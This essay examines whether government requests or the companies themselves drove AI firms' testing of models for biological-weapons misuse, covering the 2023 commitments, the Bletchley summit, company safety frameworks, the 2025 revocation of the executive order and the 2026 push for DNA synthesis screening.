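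The request is good evidence that Britain led on disclosure, but weaker evidence that it led on biosecurity, because the request concerned safety in general and let companies decide what their policies would contain. The companies had also told Sunak in May that they were considering voluntary measures, so the summit may have given them a deadline for plans they already had.

### Criticism of the agenda

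Some critics thought the summit's focus suited the companies, because if governments concentrated on what the most advanced models might do, companies would face fewer questions about bias, misinformation and other problems with products people were already using. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the social effects of AI. In July, he had called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that excluded existing models from regulation and attention.

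His criticism applies more fully to the White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful than any yet released. The British definition included models that matched the best already on the market, so it covered GPT-4. But he was right that what the definition covered would change, since a model could drop out when better ones appeared while remaining just as useful to an attacker.

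The organisers replied in their introduction to the summit that they did not mean to "minimise the wider societal risks". They argued that other international bodies and national policies could better address misinformation, discrimination and job losses, and that the summit should not duplicate this work. They limited the event to about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused, and held four public events beforehand with the Royal Society and other organisations.

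This is a reasonable explanation for leaving some subjects out, but it doesn't fully explain why biology was included. Biological weapons already had their own international process, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which Britain had promised in June to strengthen. The organisers could have answered that the convention binds states and gives companies no guidance on testing a chatbot. That is a good reason for a new forum, and it also shows how far the British government's concern had moved since June from biotechnology to AI companies' products.

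The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, wrote in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the summit had pushed long-term risks to the front of the debate, but judged it a substantive contribution to the international governance of AI. The UK government's *Chair Statement* reported that participants also had a substantive discussion of AI's effects on society, although they considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing.

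## What government requests changed in company practice, and what continued without them

The government could have spread biological testing even if companies started it. Published test results show roughly how far testing spread after the July 2023 commitments, and company conduct after President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025 gives some indication of how much of it depended on federal pressure.

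### What the seven July signatories published

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. It scored each company once, so measuring change requires comparing its findings with earlier company reports. A company with no published record of tests may still have run them and kept the results private for security reasons.

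| Company | Published before 21 July 2023 | Published from then to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Expert tests of GPT-4 for weapons risks | A biology experiment with 100 participants |
| Anthropic | No findings yet, though its biology study was nearly finished | The study's findings, then a policy linking tests to release |
| Google | No biological test in its PaLM 2 report | CBRN tests of Gemini |
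| Meta | A brief mention of weapons tests on Llama 2 | An attack-planning experiment with Llama 3 |
| Amazon | No record found | CBRN tests of its Nova models |
| Microsoft | No record found for its own models | No CBRN results for its Phi-4 model |
| Inflection | No record found | A statement that its CBRN red teaming was expanding |

The change is clearest in Google's reports. The *PaLM 2 Technical Report* of May 2023 examined toxic language, social bias and the repetition of training data, but reported no test for biological weapons. In a later revision of *Gemini* (2023), the report on PaLM 2's successor, Google described asking the model 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Experts judged how accurate the answers were and how useful they would be to a non-expert. Google concluded that its models were unlikely to give out chemical, biological, radiological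 or nuclear information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

In 2023 Google also began bringing in outside testers, chosen for their expertise in a range of areas, including those named in the White House commitments, the executive order and the Bletchley Declaration. This is unusually direct evidence that official texts affected what a company tested. But for its own tests of dangerous capabilities, Google cited *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere had published in May 2023, two months before the commitments. Officials probably influenced Google's choice of outside testers more than its decision to test.

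*Llama 2* (2023), dated two days before the White House announcement in July, reports that Meta had tested whether the model could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The paper calls the findings "marginal" and gives no details. More than 350 people took part in the red teaming overall, but Meta did not list biology among their areas of expertise. The date does not establish that Meta acted independently, because the White House must have discussed the commitments with it before announcing them.

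A year later Meta reported a much more careful experiment in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code and a library of scientific papers. Meta found no significant uplift from the model and judged the risk of releasing it to be low.

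The White House had asked for red teaming, not controlled experiments like Meta's. Meta's design resembles that of RAND's planning study, published six months earlier. OpenAI ran its own comparison in early 2024, with more than twice as many participants as RAND, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of published studies. The method therefore probably spread through research rather than official requests. Meta also had its own reason to be careful, because anyone could download its models and it could not recall them afterwards.

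Amazon published its first results in December 2024, about 17 months after it signed. In *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon said it hired the consultancy Deloitte to test for biological risks, using 30 questions about knowledge that could help someone develop or use biological weapons. A second firm covered radiological and nuclear risks, and a group at Carnegie Mellon University covered chemistry. By then a company without its own biosecurity staff could hire specialists, as Anthropic had hired Gryphon in 2023.

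Microsoft published safety results for Phi-4, but none for CBRN risks. Its record is hard to interpret because it also sold access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had tested. Inflection said only that its CBRN red teaming was expanding. Wang and colleagues found this statement in a document Inflection wrote in response to a British government request before the Bletchley summit. The request thus led Inflection to make a public statement about biological testing, but not to publish results.

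OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies in the survey that had tested for all five kinds of risk in the White House text. They were also the only two with agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, direct access to their models. The companies that had examined biology before the commitments were still ahead 17 months later, so the commitments probably did little to start testing at those companies.

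The case for government influence is stronger at Google, Meta and Amazon, which all published more after signing than before. But companies also learned from one another. Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, and its six members had the six highest overall scores. The survey cannot separate the effect of signing from that of belonging to the forum or building more capable models. Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories of future commitments report what they had changed as a result, because the public record did not show this.

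### The companies that signed in September

Eight more companies made the commitments in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The July text had applied only to models more powerful than any on the market, but for these eight the White House changed the scope to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. The September commitments could therefore apply to a company that never trained a rival to GPT-4.

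This wider scope produced little published biological testing. Cohere's safety tests did not cover CBRN risks, IBM's report on its Granite 3.0 model had no CBRN results, and Nvidia's descriptions of its red teaming covered the subject too little to earn a point. Wang and colleagues scored each company on three indicators for red teaming of all kinds. Adding up their scores gives 12 out of a possible 21 for the seven July signatories and 5 out of 24 for the eight September signatories.

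Some of the later signatories had little reason to test for biological misuse, since they mainly sold services built on other companies' models, or models for narrower purposes such as making images. The difference in testing among signatories suggests that signing mattered less than the kind of model a company built. Biological testing spread mainly among companies whose models might soon be good enough at science to be dangerous, and those companies might have adopted it without a request.

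### How two companies tied biology to release decisions

The commitments did not specify how the results of biological tests should affect a release. By the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had each written a policy to settle this.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. At level 2, where Anthropic placed its existing models, a model might give some instructions for making a biological weapon, but they would be too unreliable to be useful or also available through a search engine. At level 3, a model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or show some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic promised not to release a level 3 model if expert red teamers found a meaningful risk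 of catastrophic misuse, and to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

OpenAI published a test version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Under the framework, OpenAI would grade models as low, medium, high or critical on four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. For CBRN, "high" included a model that could help someone with only basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat. OpenAI would release a model only if its grade was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing a model whose grade stayed critical.

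Officials seem to have had little influence on these rules. Neither the White House nor the British government had written comparable thresholds for the companies to copy. Anthropic's comparison with search engines and textbooks follows from its own biology study, in which it had examined what a model added beyond what was on the internet. Anthropic credited the broader approach to ARC Evals, an outside non-profit that tested AI models. OpenAI's four kinds of risk only partly match the White House list. OpenAI included persuasion, which was not on the list, and left out bias. Its CBRN category was already in the GPT-4 system card.

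The White House commitments affected some of the less demanding parts of company practice. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards for existing models overlapped considerably with what it had promised the White House. It may have written the promises into its policy, or the White House may have asked for things Anthropic already did. Both are plausible, since Anthropic had advocated the commitments.

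The case that governments influenced timing is stronger. Anthropic's policy appeared two weeks after Britain announced that summit participants would discuss how companies managed risk. OpenAI announced the team behind its framework on 26 October, six days before the summit, and mentioned the summit in its announcement. The summit gave both companies a reason to have something to show by the autumn. But OpenAI published the framework itself almost seven weeks after the summit ended, too late to serve that purpose.

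Anthropic and OpenAI started this kind of policy, and governments then helped to spread it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all seven July signatories, signed new safety commitments. They agreed, among other things, to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks covering biological weapons in early February 2025, within days of the Paris meeting. The deadline very likely explains why these three competitors published within about a week of each other.

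### The revocation as a test

Those three frameworks appeared less than a month after Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the duty to report red-team results to the Commerce Department. If companies had worked on biological risks only because of the order, they would probably have tested less, published less or weakened their safeguards after the revocation.

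In February 2025, Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days over a biology result. In March, it reported in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) that Claude had gone within a year from doing worse than leading virologists to comfortably beating them on a test of practical virology lab problems designed by the research group SecureBio. In a small trial, novices with the newest model wrote better plans for a biological attack than those without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic concluded that its models could not yet reliably guide a novice but were getting closer to the threshold for level 3 safeguards.

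Anthropic applied those safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They included stronger protection against theft of the model and classifiers that check conversations in real time to block help with CBRN weapons. Anthropic had no proof that the model had crossed the threshold, and could have used that as a reason to wait.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it classified ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risks. This version of its chatbot could browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the classification as a precaution. It could still sell the system because it judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough.

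Google also kept testing. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (March 2025) describes multiple-choice tests of biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge on a model that anyone could download, and reports that the model showed little knowledge of these subjects. *Gemini 2.5* (July 2025) reports that Google's main model often gave detailed and accurate answers to questions also put to earlier models. Google still thought that models developed before its next round of tests were unlikely to reach its threshold for serious CBRN risk.

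This is good evidence against the simplest claim, that companies tested for biological misuse only because the executive order made them report it. But the order only required companies to report their results, and several other pressures remained after that requirement ended, so its removal is a weak test of how companies respond to pressure.

### What else could have kept companies testing

Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the July 2023 commitments when Trump rescinded the executive order, so the companies were still publicly committed to biological testing.

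The new administration also stayed interested in biosecurity. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to evaluate leading models for national security risks, including biological ones, and for federally funded researchers to use DNA suppliers that screen their customers. The plan cannot have prompted Anthropic's safeguards in May or OpenAI's classification six days before it. But companies that dealt with federal security officials may already have known that the administration still considered biosecurity important.

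Governments were still testing models. Anthropic said that American and British institutes had examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release, under voluntary agreements, and that it used their analysis in deciding which safety level applied. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, was testing Claude in a classified setting for nuclear and radiological risks. The agency adapted methods that Anthropic had shared from its work in other CBRN fields.

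Laws elsewhere also gave companies reasons to continue. The European Union's AI Act placed duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025, and the accompanying code of practice includes CBRN risks among those that developers of the most advanced models must assess. California's SB 53 became law the following month. Both laws came too late to require the safeguards of May and July 2025, but companies knew the European rules were coming and may have prepared for them.

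A company whose chatbot helped someone carry out a biological attack would also face lawsuits and lasting damage to its reputation, regardless of what the president had revoked. The fear of being sued is a kind of official pressure, since courts are part of the state, but neither risk is a government request. Anthropic also gave a commercial reason, writing that planning tests and safeguards in advance helped it to "move faster, not slower" in developing new models.

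The most important complication is that the models improved. Claude overtook leading virologists on SecureBio's test during the year before the March post, so Anthropic had more reason for concern in 2025 than in 2023. Google said it had tested Gemma 3 for CBRN knowledge "owing to enhanced performance" on scientific and technical tasks. A company would do more as its models improved whether it cared about the danger or mainly feared lawsuits or new regulation, so the increase in effort does not show which motive was at work. Federal pressure may also have had some effect, and companies might have done still more if the order had stayed in force.

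Companies' conduct in 2025 is weak evidence of how their biosecurity work began. By then they had hired specialists, published policies and told customers about their tests. A company that started under pressure in 2023 might have continued because abandoning a public policy would be embarrassing. This possibility matters most for Google, Meta and Amazon. The case that OpenAI and Anthropic started independently rests on what they did before July 2023, and their conduct after the revocation adds only a little to it.

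### Testing and a weaker promise in 2026

Biological testing was still part of releasing a new model in 2026. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with substantial resources, but judged that the model had not reached the company's next threshold, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In 2023 Anthropic had worried mostly about people without expertise, and by 2026 it was also examining these more advanced threats.

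But Anthropic had also weakened one of its promises when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version added regular public reports on risk. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors.

The revocation of the executive order can't be the direct cause of this rewrite, which came 13 months later, because the order had never required every company to pause under the same conditions. Anthropic made the promise to pause on its own in 2023 and withdrew it when competitors had not accepted the same limit. Someone who thinks companies need government pressure could still point to the rewrite, because Anthropic kept the parts of its policy that it could carry out alone, such as testing and classifiers, and gave up the part that might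 have lost it its position in the market. A federal rule requiring all companies to pause would have removed that disadvantage.

The rewrite also helps to separate testing for biological misuse from pausing, both of which companies call biosecurity work. Voluntary action has lasted much better for testing than for pausing. Testing is cheap compared with training a model and produces information a company can use, while a pause is expensive and largely benefits other people.

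### Asking Congress for synthesis screening

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Meta's chief AI officer, asked Congress to make DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers. They signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) organised with the Institute for Progress. The letter also calls for suppliers to keep sales records, so that investigators could trace a dangerous sequence to its buyer.

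Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had already introduced a bill on the subject, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in February, according to Fortune. Josh Wentzel of FAI told the magazine that the letter was a chance to show legislators that AI companies and DNA suppliers shared the concern. The companies were therefore amplifying the senators' proposal, which drew on what biosecurity specialists had wanted for years. Tom Inglesby and Kevin Esvelt, who had both argued for stronger safeguards in 2023, also signed the letter.

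The letter shows that the heads of AI companies still wanted action on biosecurity when no federal order obliged them to act. It is weaker evidence of what they would give up, because DNA suppliers would pay for the screening. Some suppliers, including Twist Bioscience, also signed, but many of the largest already screened voluntarily and had little to lose from a rule requiring their competitors to do the same. The signatories acknowledged that the evidence on the present danger from AI was "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI.

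Pressure for screening also came from the states. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion piece in The Scientist by one of the letter's signatories, credits California with considering similar requirements in Assembly Bill 1864. But it argues for a single federal standard because buyers could get around a patchwork of state rules.

The federal government had fallen behind on this measure. Biden's 2023 order had led to a screening framework in 2024, but Trump revoked the order and then told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework. In July 2026 it was still unclear whether the office had done so, according to the Office of Sen. Jon Ossoff's *Sen. Ossoff Raising Concerns About Bioterrorism & Biosafety Associated with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The letter from company leaders and scientists had helped prompt Ossoff, a Democrat from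 Georgia, to open an inquiry with the office's director.
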